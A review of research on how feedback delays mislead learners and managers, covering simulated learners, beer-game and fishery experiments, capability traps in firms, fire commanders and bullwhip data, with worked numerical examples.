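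The inspector's verdict can depend on how the figures are presented. Spiller and colleagues (2019) found that people can reach opposing judgments about the same data, such as the number of jobs in the United States, depending on whether they see totals or changes. In the lake example, a graph of the discharge slopes down while a graph of the total pollutant in the lake slopes up, and both are accurate.

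Inspectors also can't rely on how confident they feel to tell whether they are right. In the experiment by Fischer and Gonzalez, people's confidence in their answers to the original questions was unrelated to whether they were right. Many of the George Mason students refused to believe that their answers were wrong. Even if the factory reports honestly, it may leave out the one number an inspector needs to judge any of these weeks, the 30 kilograms that the lake can clear.

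## Learning to choose between quick and slow payoffs

The inspector at the lake only had to judge the factory. A manager also uses such judgments to decide what to do next, and can learn the wrong policy from accurate figures. This is a particular danger when someone divides limited time or money between an activity that brings benefits immediately and one that brings them later. For example, a plant can produce more this week by skipping maintenance, but it will produce less when the machines start to fail. A student can take a job now, or stay in school and get a better one later.

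Moving effort to the slow activity lowers results at first and raises them later, a pattern researchers call "worse before better". Moving effort away from it has the opposite effect, so early results are misleading in both cases.

### A good decision that looks like a mistake

Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labor a month to divide between production and maintenance. Production hours count at once, but maintenance takes three months to affect output:

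output = √(P × M)

A workshop's output depends on the hours spent on production this month (P) and the hours spent on maintenance three months ago (M). The workshop has been spending 80 hours a month on production and 20 on maintenance, which gives an output of 40. In month 1, the manager moves 16 hours from production to maintenance, expecting a benefit within a month or two. Output falls, and in month 3 the manager moves the hours back.

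| Month | Production hours | Maintenance hours | Maintenance taking effect (M) | Output | Output if the manager had kept the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 20 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 20 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 36 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 36 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 | 48.0 |

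The reversal seems to work immediately, and output then climbs to 53.7, more than any fixed division of the hours could sustain, because the workshop is combining 80 hours of production with the benefit of the extra maintenance from months 1 and 2. A manager who credits each month's output to the same month's hours will compare 35.8 with an average of 46.8 for months 3 to 6 and conclude that the extra maintenance reduced output by 11 units a month. Keeping the extra maintenance would have added 8 units a month from month 4 on and made up the early losses by the end of month 5.

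### Four simulated learners

The manager in this example draws a crude conclusion from a few months of data. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, asked whether someone with a better method and more experience would do better. They simulated a decision maker who divides 100 units of effort among three activities, with this payoff:

payoff = A^(1/2) × B^(1/3) × C^(1/6)

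A, B and C are the amounts of effort whose effects arrive in the current period. The best division is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which gives a payoff of 36.4. The researchers deliberately made this division easy to find by keeping the formula fixed and giving the payoff a single peak, so a learner can't get stuck on a lower one. Dividing the effort equally earns 92 percent of the best payoff, and a random division earns 74.5 percent on average.

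Each learner assumes a certain delay for each activity and credits the current payoff to the effort it spent that long ago. If the assumed delay is three periods, today's payoff counts as evidence about the effort of three periods ago. The researchers then tried four rules for using this evidence, and ran each of them 100 times without any delay, for 240 periods:

| Rule | How the learner uses a result | Final payoff, as a share of the best | Periods until it settled |
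|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Adds value to each activity according to the effort credited and the size of the payoff, while older value fades | 93.8% | 52 |
| Myopic search | Moves toward the credited division if the payoff is at least as high as its recent average, and otherwise stays put | 97.4% | 86 |
| Correlation | Shifts effort toward activities that have tended to rise and fall with the payoff | 99.8% | 58 |
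| Regression | Knows the form of the equation, estimates the exponents from all past data and calculates the best division | 99.7% | 41 |

All the learners also vary their effort at random to discover better divisions. They experiment less when recent attempts have brought no improvement.

When there was no delay, three of the four rules came close to the optimum, but the reinforcement rule did barely better than an equal division would have. Rahmandad and colleagues conclude that all four rules find the optimum in this case, which overstates how well the reinforcement rule did.

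The researchers then delayed the first activity, which has the largest influence on the payoff, by up to 16 periods, but the learners still assumed that it took effect at once. As the delay grew, all four rules eventually did worse than picking a division at random at the start and never changing it, even though the learners had 20 years of experience if a period is a month. The correlation and regression rules did better than the other two. The regression learner had the right equation but matched payoffs with effort from the wrong periods.

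In another 3,000 simulations, the researchers varied the true delay and the assumed delay independently. For each period of error in the assumed delay, the regression learner lost 2.6 percentage points of the best payoff, the correlation learner 1.8, the myopic learner 1.2 and the reinforcement learner 0.7. The regression learner, which used the most sophisticated rule, still had the highest average payoff.

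### When the learner knows the delay

According to the abstract of the later journal version, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), all four rules reliably find the best division if the learner judges the delay correctly. The conference paper, however, describes a problem even for a learner who correctly assumes a three-period delay. The learner finds out how it should have changed its effort three periods ago, but it has tried other divisions since then, so the same change may no longer be an improvement.

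In the 3,000 simulations, each extra period of true delay lowered the correlation learner's performance by 1.7 points, on top of any loss from misjudging the delay. Longer delays had no clear effect on the reinforcement and myopic learners. After the researchers accounted for errors in judging the delay, the regression learner did slightly better with longer delays. It estimates the whole equation, so old data are as useful to it as new data. The two versions of the paper may disagree because they tested delays of different lengths or because the model changed between them.

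Knowing the delay helps these simulated learners more than it helped people in Brehmer's 1995 fire experiment or Heineken and colleagues' temperature task, who did no better when told about it. The simulated learners have an exact record of their past effort and always look up the right period, whereas people have to remember what they did several decisions ago and keep it separate from what they have done since.

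### Why settling early lasts

Many of the simulated learners with the wrong delay settled, rather than continually revising their conclusions as might be expected when those conclusions keep failing. In the 3,000 simulations, the myopic learner settled in 80 percent of runs, even though its average payoff was only 63 percent of the best possible. For the myopic and correlation rules, larger errors about the delay made settling slightly more likely.

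In the workshop, a poor division of effort can look like the best one. The manager has gone back to 80 hours of production and 20 of maintenance, and has concluded that more maintenance lowers output. The manager now moves 2 more hours into production every month. Output rises to 40.5, 41.0 and 41.5 because the earlier maintenance is still taking effect, then drops to 39.8 in the fourth month and 37.9 in the fifth. Changes in both directions have now led to output below 40, and returning to 80 and 20 will eventually bring it back to 40. The manager has good reason to think this is the right balance, yet an even split would produce 50.

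After that, the manager has little reason to experiment. Nobody tells the manager that 50 is possible, so without experiments nothing contradicts the conclusion. If the manager occasionally tries more maintenance but stops within three months, the trial will seem to confirm the mistake, because only the costs will have appeared by then. Repeating such short trials would make the manager more confident without providing better evidence.

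This trap may be easier to escape in practice than in the model, because the simulated learners never question their assumptions about the delay. A real manager could ask an engineer how long maintenance takes to pay off, or simply wait longer. Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model this kind of learning, but they expect it to be difficult. Economists took decades to agree on how long capital investment takes, and a disappointing result doesn't reveal that the delay is the problem. The simulations show that a wrong belief about a delay is enough to make several sensible ways of learning fail. They don't measure how often people hold such beliefs, though the researchers built the model because managers at a manufacturing company had drawn the same wrong lesson.

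### How delays multiply the possibilities

Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, found that delays make learning much harder even when the organization does not misjudge their length. In the model, an organization chooses one of three actions each period, and its payoff depends on that action and those of the previous K periods. The organization keeps track of all these actions, so it always looks back far enough.

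In the basic version, the best strategy is to choose action 0 for K periods, earning nothing, and then to choose action 2 and earn 1. If K is 4, the organization earns 1 every five periods. To discover this strategy, it has to search the combinations of its last K actions and its next action. With three actions to choose from, there are 3^(K+1) combinations, which means 9 for a delay of one period, 243 for four periods and 2,187 for six. In the simulations, each extra period of delay multiplied the time needed to learn by about 2.6, so lengthening the delay from one period to six multiplied it by more than 120.

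The organization learns by a standard method from machine learning called Q-learning. It values an action at the immediate payoff plus a fraction (here half) of the value of the best action available next. Suppose K is 3, all values start at zero, and each new estimate replaces the old one. The organization happens to choose 0, 0, 0 and then 2, and earns 1. These are the values it assigns as it repeats the sequence:

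| Time through the sequence | First action | Second action | Third action | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0625 |

Credit moves back by one action with each pass through the sequence. (The last action's value rises slightly on the fourth pass, to 1 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 1.0625, because it leads back to the first action, which now has a value of 0.125.) The first action looks worthless until the organization has completed the sequence four times, and in the meantime the organization may abandon the sequence for something that has already produced a small reward.

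Early accidents therefore strongly affect which actions an organization settles on. Rahmandad examined ten randomly chosen simulated organizations after 40,000 periods with K = 4. All ten had settled into a cycle of actions, but only one had found the best cycle. The others repeated various inferior ones, although all ten faced the same problem and learned by the same rule. Across 100 such simulations, the organizations had tried 78 percent of the combinations fewer than ten times each. The loss from settling was moderate, however, as organizations with the same delay and the basic settings achieved about 85 percent of the possible gain.

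The timing of experiments also mattered. When organizations spent the first 60 percent of their time choosing at random among actions they had already tried, 96 percent found the best strategy with K = 4, and 84 percent with K = 6. Rahmandad also made them follow their conclusions more strictly afterward, which may explain part of this success. The random phase lasted 2,400 periods with K = 4 and 14,400 with K = 6, too long for any real firm. When Rahmandad instead changed the payoffs halfway through, organizations that renewed their experiments achieved 20 percent of the possible gain, the same as those that did not, because they soon went back to choosing by their old beliefs.

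### People running a service firm

Experiments are needed to find out whether delays also lead people to inferior strategies. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) reports two, both with a simulated service firm. The simulation resembles a real puzzle that Rahmandad and Ton describe in *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?* Case studies suggest that businesses such as retailers can profitably offer a living wage, stable schedules and engaging work, yet few of them do.

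An earlier conference report, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes the task in detail. Participants set the firm's pay and the structure of its jobs. Two combinations work well. On the "low road", the firm keeps labor costs down with low pay and simple, standardized tasks, while on the "high road" it pays more and invests in a capable workforce. The high road is 50 percent more profitable in the long run, but a firm that moves toward it bears the costs before it sees the benefits.

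The researchers recruited 859 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A third of them passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 completed the experiment attentively. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to short or long delays, and to profits with or without random noise. Participants practiced for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters and then chose a final strategy.

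People who had practiced with long delays chose lower pay and simpler jobs, farther from the high road, and their strategies earned less profit (p < 0.01). They were paid to find the strategy with the best long-term results, so impatience alone doesn't explain their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delays affected what people learned.

The size of the effect is less clear. In the statistical model for profit, delay has a coefficient of −3,448, but this is probably not the difference between the long-delay and short-delay groups. The model also includes noise and the interaction between noise and delay, and its standard errors don't fit the usual coding of noise as 0 or 1. If the researchers coded it as 1 or 2, long delays reduced profit by about 2,100 without noise and 700 with it, in units that the report does not specify. The whole model, including participants' age,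 education and experience, explained only 7 percent of the variation in profit, and people in the same condition still made very different choices.

Noise reduced profit when delays were short but had almost no effect when they were long, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.1). People with long delays may have already missed the benefits of the high road, so adding noise did little more to obscure them.

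According to the abstract of the conference report, "most decision makers converge to the inefficient strategy", but the report gives no percentage. Others can check this claim using Rahmandad and Gary's data and code, which are public according to *The Contributions*, a set of editors' assessments of articles in the journal's special issue on experiments.

The published article adds that delays and uncertainty can also impair learning by leading people to stick with the strategy they favored before they started. The simulated learners had no such preferences because they began with random divisions of effort. For people, the effect of a delay may therefore depend on what they already believe. It can help someone who already believes in the high road stay on it through bad quarters, but it can also keep someone who believes the opposite from ever trying it. The general participants and the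 experienced managers both moved toward quick returns when delays were longer, but the managers trusted their earlier beliefs more and did worse when those beliefs didn't fit the task.

Participants may have credited profits to the wrong decisions, as the simulated learners did, or they may have understood that the high road would take time but had too few quarters to find out whether it was worth it. These results don't establish which explanation is right. Özgün and Barlas faced a similar question with their lotion game, where even a systematic search program learned little once sales responded late. Asking participants before each choice when they expect its effects to appear could help separate the two explanations.

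## Whether the laboratory findings hold for experienced practitioners

The field case closest to supervision suggests that delays can mislead experienced managers too. Managers have years to learn how a plant responds to them, whereas most participants in these experiments were new to the task and spent only a few hours on it. The managers in the field case judge work mainly by its output and, like overseers of AI agents, can't watch everything that goes into it.

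### Pressure that seems to work

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so few companies benefit from programs to improve their processes, even when the methods are sound. Over a decade, they conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries including semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars, using interviews, observation and company records.

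Repenning and Sterman's explanation starts with two ways to raise output. Workers can spend more time producing, which helps immediately but only while they keep it up. They can also spend time on maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects, which makes every later hour more productive. Repenning and Sterman call this productivity capability and treat it as a stock that improvement work adds to and that wear and outdated procedures reduce. Improving the yield of machines in a simple workshop takes a few months, while improving something as complex as product development can take several years.

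Capability declines slowly, so a supervisor who postpones maintenance saves money and gets more output for a while. In one example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and thinks the workers are lazy. Under pressure, the workers give up two hours of breaks and web surfing and take the other four from maintenance, training and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and attributes all of it to harder work, overestimating the increase in effort by a factor of three.

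Suppose each worker started with 30 productive hours a week and made 10 units an hour. From the fourth month, each worker's hourly output falls by half a unit each month because the machines have been neglected.

| Month | Productive hours a week | Units per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 1–3 | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| 4 | 36 | 9.5 | 342 |
| 5 | 36 | 9 | 324 |
| 6 | 36 | 8.5 | 306 |
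| 7 | 36 | 8 | 288 |

By month 7, the workers produce less than they did at the start, even though they work 20 percent longer. The manager remembers that they produced 360 units when they were trying, and concludes that they have slacked off again. More pressure seems the obvious remedy, since it worked last time. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error, because blaming the workers leads to actions that seem to justify the blame. They call the resulting decline a capability trap.

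The workers often make the mistake harder to discover by hiding their shortcuts, because they don't want to admit that they can't meet every target. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would come to light first. When managers find out, they conclude that their staff can't be trusted and monitor them more closely. One boss made a project manager phone in a status report every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took up time it needed. The team solved the problem soon afterward, which confirmed the boss's belief that the calls worked.

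These managers face a harder problem than Rahmandad and colleagues' simulated learners, which had information on how their effort was allocated. A manager who knows exactly how long neglected maintenance takes to cause breakdowns will still misjudge the effect of the pressure if nobody tells them that maintenance has stopped.

### How far the cases can be trusted

One company spent millions on a new product development process with little result, and its managers and engineers disagreed about why. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers and a "Wild West culture". The engineers said they had no time to take the training courses and had to learn the new tools while using them on live projects.

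Repenning and Sterman have good reason to side with the engineers. The general manager wanted 50 percent more throughput within two years, and the company launched many new projects before the process had saved anyone any time. But interviews can't establish how much slack the engineers had. Even in the hypothetical six-hour example, a third of the extra time comes from idleness, so the manager is partly right. Repenning and Sterman don't report a measured split between effort and shortcuts for any real workforce.

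Case studies of failure have a more general weakness. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, point out that researchers who start from a bad outcome and search backward for errors will usually find some, though the same decisions may have looked reasonable at the time and may have turned out well elsewhere. Their own account of the Chernobyl disaster is open to this problem. They think the operators had probably broken safety rules before without consequences, which would have taught them that the rules mattered less than they did. This is plausible, but readers who know the outcome will find it more convincing than they should.

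The best figures come from the chemical company Du Pont, where a 1991 internal study found that the company spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team led by the manager Winston Ledet modeled the problem and traced it to a capability trap. When budgets shrank, the plants still had to repair whatever broke, so they cut planned maintenance. More equipment then broke, which left mechanics even less time to prevent failures.

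The team turned its model into a role-playing game and had run it for about 1,200 people by the end of 1992. Players who increased planned maintenance had to shut down working machines to service them, so costs rose and running time fell before the benefits appeared. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the program, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not.

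British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, which might have ended the program if the managers had not already experienced the same rise in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. For eight years, people on the team had known about the waste and how to stop it.

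These results fit the theory well, but nobody assigned plants to the program at random, and the plants that took it up may already have had more willing managers. At Lima, BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. Some employees left, and those who stayed had an unusually strong reason to make the program work. The cases are good evidence that experienced managers can fall into this trap and that some can get out, but they can't show how common the trap is. Repenning and Sterman say they saw the same dynamics in almost every organization they studied, but those organizations were companies trying to fix something.

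### Ranchers and the beer game

Executives were among the players in both of Sterman's games, and most of the logistics professionals in Croson and Donohue's experiment also underweighted the supply line. But these samples were not designed to measure the effect of experience.

*Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) draws on about ten years of games from a ranch management institute in Texas, where most players were agricultural managers or conservation professionals, typically with 15 years of experience or more. It compares these with games from a course in South Dakota, where most players were undergraduates. The same instructor ran all the games. Changing the supply of beef takes about three years, so if living with delays teaches people to allow for them, the Texas players should have done well.

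To deal with bookkeeping errors, the researchers fed each team's orders into a computer model of the game and recalculated the costs. They dropped 20 of the 64 teams because their records didn't fit. The remaining 44 teams' costs averaged $4,802, 23.5 times Sterman's benchmark and 2.4 times the average of Sterman's own teams.

These results don't establish that ranchers are worse at the beer game than MIT students and executives. Sterman kept only a few games for analysis, and Turner and colleagues describe them as generally the best ones. A few very poor results also greatly raised the ranchers' average cost. The worst quarter of their teams spent more than $10,000 each on average, while the ten best spent $1,278, well below Sterman's average. Still, these figures provide no evidence that experience with the long delays in raising cattle helps people manage the delays in the game.

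The comparison with students is fairer, since everyone played under the same conditions:

| | Mostly managers (38 teams) | Mostly students (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 46 | 24 |
| Average cost per team | $4,988 | $3,623 |
| Factory's average weekly order after its stock had recovered | 13.8 cases | 5.2 cases |

The difference in cost could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), and with only six student teams, the comparison could have missed a large advantage for either group. Orders placed late in the game are more informative. Customers were buying 8 cases a week, so a chain with too much beer needed to order fewer than 8 for a while. The students' factories did this, but the managers' factories kept ordering well above 8 (p < 0.05).

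Turner and colleagues think the managers had escaped the shortage by ordering heavily and then stuck with what had worked. The experienced managers in Rahmandad and Gary's research behaved similarly, trusting their earlier beliefs more than other participants did. Turner and colleagues also cite research on aging and learning, but this is less persuasive because the older adults in the studies for which they give ages were at least 60, while the managers' average age was 46. The managers may also have been holding extra stock on purpose, as insurance against their teammates.

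In an earlier study, Brunstein and colleagues found that knowledge of a field did not protect people from errors about stocks and flows, but this was an even weaker test of experience. According to Turner and colleagues, the study's experienced and inexperienced groups were only a year and a half apart, and one group worked on paper while the other worked online.

### A fishery with one owner

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) gave each of 83 participants, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, sole ownership of a simulated fish population that nobody had fished before. Sole ownership removed the usual explanation for overfishing, the tragedy of the commons, in which each boat owner gains by catching more from shared waters and everyone bears the loss. Participants still built fleets that were on average 60 percent too large, and reduced the fish population to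 15 percent below its best level.

A simple example shows why an untouched fishery invites this mistake. Suppose the sea holds at most 1,000 tons of fish, and a population of S tons grows each year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000).

A hundred boats can catch 20 percent of the fish every year. In the first year they bring in 200 tons. The population then shrinks until its growth matches the catch, at 500 tons, and from then on the same boats catch only 100 tons a year. The early catches were larger because the boats were also removing fish that had accumulated before anyone arrived. An owner who takes the first year as normal and adds 60 boats will eventually reduce the population to 200 tons and the annual catch to 64 tons.

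Moxnes's participants did not let things go that far. They set tough quotas, as Norway's authorities have done, and so presumably left part of their expensive fleets idle. Because the averages cover the whole group, they show that people who know fishing can make this mistake, but not whether they make it less often than others.

Better information about growth might help people manage renewable resources. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set quotas for reindeer in a Norwegian county where the herds had overgrazed the lichen they live on. On average, participants achieved 29 percent of the best possible income. Those who received exact figures on how fast lichen regrows earned an average of 509 million Norwegian kroner, or 43 percent of the potential, compared with 175 million for the others. An explanation of how the lichen system works made no significant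 difference. Moxnes doesn't report the participants' occupations, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced herders. *Not only the tragedy of the commons* (2000) summarizes four experiments of this kind, in which participants also overinvested.

### Fire commanders who act without a visible plan

Brehmer's students had trouble judging how far a fire would spread before help arrived. Professional commanders have seen real fires spread, but it is hard to compare them directly with students because different researchers tend to study the two groups. *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement* (Funke, 2001) explains that research on naturalistic decision making mostly observes experts at work in their own fields, while research on complex problem solving mostly gives computer simulations to novices. Funke considers the differences between the two approaches minor, but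 they are a serious obstacle to finding out what experience adds, because both the people and the tasks differ.

In a United Kingdom field study, researchers fitted experienced commanders with helmet cameras and analyzed recordings from 33 incidents. After sizing up the situation, commanders were more likely to go straight to action than to form a plan first. Gary Klein and colleagues had found the same in 1989, when they asked experienced North American commanders to recall past incidents.

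Going straight to action can be a sign of skill. A fire commander who has met the same situation many times may recognize how to respond, or may form a plan without saying so. But acting at once is dangerous when the first cue suggests the wrong response. If people are trapped in a burning building, a commander will want to send crews in immediately, but the smoke may show that the fire is about to explode.

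In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) tested whether commanders would anticipate more if prompted. Their first experiment involved 48 volunteers with an average of 12 years in command. Half got about an hour of standard training, while the other half learned to ask themselves three questions before acting: what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. All then took charge of three virtual-reality incidents, including a house fire with a missing child.

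Commanders with the standard training tended to go from assessment directly to action. Those who had learned the questions were more likely to state a plan and to anticipate how the incident would develop, for example by creating a firebreak because water alone would not stop the spread. Cohen-Hatton and Honey got similar results in two further experiments, one of which used a real burning house. So commanders can think ahead, but a dozen years of experience didn't ensure that they did so aloud. The experiments mainly measured how commanders reached decisions and included no novices, so we can't tell from them whether experienced commanders misjudge delays as badly as Brehmer's students did.

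### Whether real orders swing more than sales

If experienced managers made the same mistakes as beer game players, companies' orders should vary more than their sales. Two large studies of American data seem to conflict on whether orders do vary more.

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared each industry's sales with the goods flowing into it. Wholesale industries amplified swings in demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) used quarterly accounts from 1974 to 2008 to study more than 4,000 individual public companies, and found that about two-thirds amplified swings in demand. On average, the variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its sales by 15.8 percent.

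Both results can be true because firms respond differently to seasonal and unexpected changes in demand. A toy maker knows that Christmas is coming and can produce steadily all year, so its production swings less than its sales. An unexpected change gives it no time to prepare, and it may overreact. The Christmas peak comes at the same time for all toy makers, but unexpected changes differ from firm to firm and largely cancel out in industry totals.

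Suppose ten firms have the same season and independent surprises of equal size. Each firm halves the variance that comes from the season and enlarges the variance that comes from surprises by two-thirds:

| | Sales: season | Sales: surprises | Sales: total variance | Orders: season | Orders: surprises | Orders: total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
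| Average of ten firms | 40 | 6 | 46 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Averaging ten independent surprises divides their variance by ten but does not reduce the seasonal variation that the firms share. The industry's orders vary 35 percent less than its sales, even though each firm's orders vary 20 percent more than its own sales.

Bray and Mendelson confirmed this explanation with their own data. When they combined firms into broader and broader industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8 percent to 5.5, then to 1.2, and finally to −1.7. Cachon and colleagues had suggested that firms might amplify even if their industries did not. In their data, 39 of 75 industries amplified with seasonal swings included, and 61 did with those swings removed.

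Firms are the right level for a comparison with the beer game, because each player runs one. The game also has no seasons. But the effect in real firms is much smaller than in the laboratory. In Croson and Donohue's games, variance increased 5.4-fold from retailer to factory, or about 75 percent at each of the three steps. The comparison is rough, since quarterly accounts combine all of a company's products and so probably hide some of the swings. Companies also have ordering software that can count goods on order, which the beer game's players had to do in their heads.

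Firms can also amplify swings in demand without making a mistake. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm that orders optimally will amplify them if running short or overstocking costs enough compared with changing production. About 30 percent of the amplification of unseasonal demand came from changes that firms knew about more than nine months ahead, which doesn't look like the panic of a beer game. The average amplification also fell by about a third after 1995, when information technology was getting cheaper, though the timing alone doesn't establish why. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) examines whether the swings arise in shipping, manufacturing or ordering, and only those that arise in ordering would resemble the players' error.

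### Objections to the simulations

Some psychologists doubt that the laboratory results form a single body of evidence. Funke objects that microworlds differ too much to compare. Researchers program each one differently, so when participants fail, the cause could be the delay or some peculiarity of the program. Even the names of the variables can change how well people do.

His remedy is to build many tasks from the same equations. One example has two inputs that the participant controls, A and B, and two outputs, Y and Z:

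Y(t+1) = 2A(t)

Z(t+1) = 3A(t) − 2B(t) + 0.5Y(t) + 0.9Z(t)

If everything starts at zero and the participant sets A to 10 for one period, Z rises to 30 in the next period and 37 in the one after, because A also affects Z through Y. Then Z slowly declines. A researcher could present this same system as fertilizer and crops to one group and as advertising and sales to another. Any difference in the results would have to come from the labels, because the delays are identical.

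Funke's criticism rules out some comparisons, such as ranking ranchers against reindeer managers when one result is costs of 23 times a benchmark and the other is an income of 29 percent of the optimum. The criticism is less of a problem for the general finding that people overshoot. They do so in tasks about beer, machines, T-shirts and fishing fleets, which different researchers programmed for different purposes, so the peculiarities of one program can't explain it. How much harm a delay does, and whether feedback makes it worse, depend far more on the task than overshooting does.

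Another objection is that, as Brehmer pointed out in 1992, individual scores had no stable relation to ability test results. In 1999, Rigas and Brehmer again found only a weak correlation between a standard intelligence test and two dynamic tasks. The reason may be that microworlds require something intelligence tests don't measure, or that a score from one or two games is mostly luck.

Luck alone can hide a strong relation. If r is the true correlation between two abilities, a researcher can expect to observe

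r × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second),

where a reliability of 1 means that a score contains no chance variation. With a true correlation of 0.6, a reliability of 0.9 for the intelligence test and 0.4 for the microworld, the observed correlation would be only 0.36. Later researchers tested 173 employees on two dynamic tasks and two intelligence tests, each on two occasions, so that they could separate lasting differences from chance. They found a substantial relation with intelligence, and performance on the dynamic tasks also helped to predict supervisors' ratings.

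Luck makes a single score a poor basis for choosing a fire chief or a plant manager. It affects comparisons between groups less, since it tends to average out over many players, but six student teams is a small sample.

### Why air traffic controllers succeed

Air traffic controllers are the most awkward case for anyone who thinks people can't manage dynamic systems. Aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks, each instruction changes the situation for the next, and controllers almost always keep them apart. They work under conditions that a plant manager or a rancher seldom has:

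| | Wait before an action shows results | Chances to learn | Stability | Pending effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Usually seconds or minutes | Many in every shift | Fixed procedures, familiar routes | Radar, and a record of instructions already given |
| Rancher | About three years to change beef supply | Perhaps ten full cycles in a career | Weather and prices vary | Young animals are visible, other ranchers' plans are not |
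| Plant manager | Months or years | Few | Machines, products and staff change | Wear and skipped maintenance are easy to miss |

Nobody has varied all these conditions among practitioners, so their importance is an inference, though one that fits the evidence. A short delay leaves less time for other actions to interfere and lets people connect a result with what they did. Many repetitions let them correct a wrong idea about the delay. Both help only if the system stays much the same. Paich and Sterman's players improved by learning roughly how large the market was, which worked because the market stayed that size.

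Repetition can also entrench a mistake. A manager who presses for output every quarter is rewarded promptly, and the breakdowns this causes come too late to be blamed on the pressure. Ten years of this experience would leave the manager firmly convinced that pressure works.

Tools that show pending effects can interrupt the pattern only if people use them. The capital investment game displayed the supply line on the screen, but most players gave it little or no weight. A controller's record of instructions is harder to ignore because it is part of the routine for giving the next instruction. A plant could similarly list overdue maintenance next to each week's output, so that a manager who sees 360 units also sees that most of the increase came from putting off four hours of maintenance per worker.

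## What helps people learn when outcomes come late

Managers whose decisions take months to show results lack the quick feedback and constant repetition that air traffic controllers get on the job. Researchers have tried to help people in this position with simulated practice, simpler displays, explanations, ready-made rules and warnings about common errors. Many of these aids raise scores on the task people trained on, but it is much less clear whether the gains carry over to a changed task.

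### Twenty beer games in a row

Sterman tested his players on a single beer game. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people from Carnegie Mellon University play it 20 times each. Each person ran the distributor for 52 simulated weeks per game, making 1,040 ordering decisions in all, while a computer ran the other three firms. Demand started at 4 cases a week, rose to 8, fell back to 4, dropped to 2 and returned to 4. Each change could come up to two weeks early or late, so players couldn't memorize the dates.

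Half of the players thought aloud during games 1, 11 and 20, and the researchers counted what they mentioned:

| | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $372 | $153 | $91 |
| Mentions of the wholesaler's orders | 17.9 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Mentions of the player's own stock or backlog | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Mentions of the supply line | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Mentions of demand at the retailer | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
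| Plans and predictions | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |

The supply line's share of the information players mentioned rose from about 5 percent to 26 percent. Players also learned to watch the retailer, where a change in demand appeared before it reached the distributor. The paper labels its counts of what players mentioned as counts for each order, but a player is unlikely to mention stock 17 times before placing one order, so they are probably totals for a game.

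This is good evidence against the claim that people can't learn such tasks at all. Fu and Gonzalez attribute that claim to Sterman, but Sterman's example of drinkers who learn to pace themselves already allows for learning when effects come soon and have an obvious cause. Playing many games on a computer comes close to those conditions. A player who orders too much soon sees the surplus arrive and can try something else in the next game.

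The task was also easier than Sterman's. The computer firms passed on demand without enlarging it, so the distributor never faced the surges that nervous teammates cause. Before the first game, players had to repeat a 20-week practice scenario until they kept stock and backlog below 20 cases and the total cost below $100, which took them 3.4 attempts on average. Even in their first full game, players had lower costs than the typical firm in Sterman's sample, which accumulated about $507 in some 36 weeks, though the demand patterns differed too much for a close comparison.

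Demand also followed the same sequence in all 20 games. By the last game, a player who predicted a rise in orders may have understood the supply chain or just remembered the sequence. Fu and Gonzalez conclude that players had learned to generalize from experience, but moving the changes in demand by a week or two is a mild test of that. They did not test the trained players with a new pattern of demand, a longer delivery time, or human teammates.

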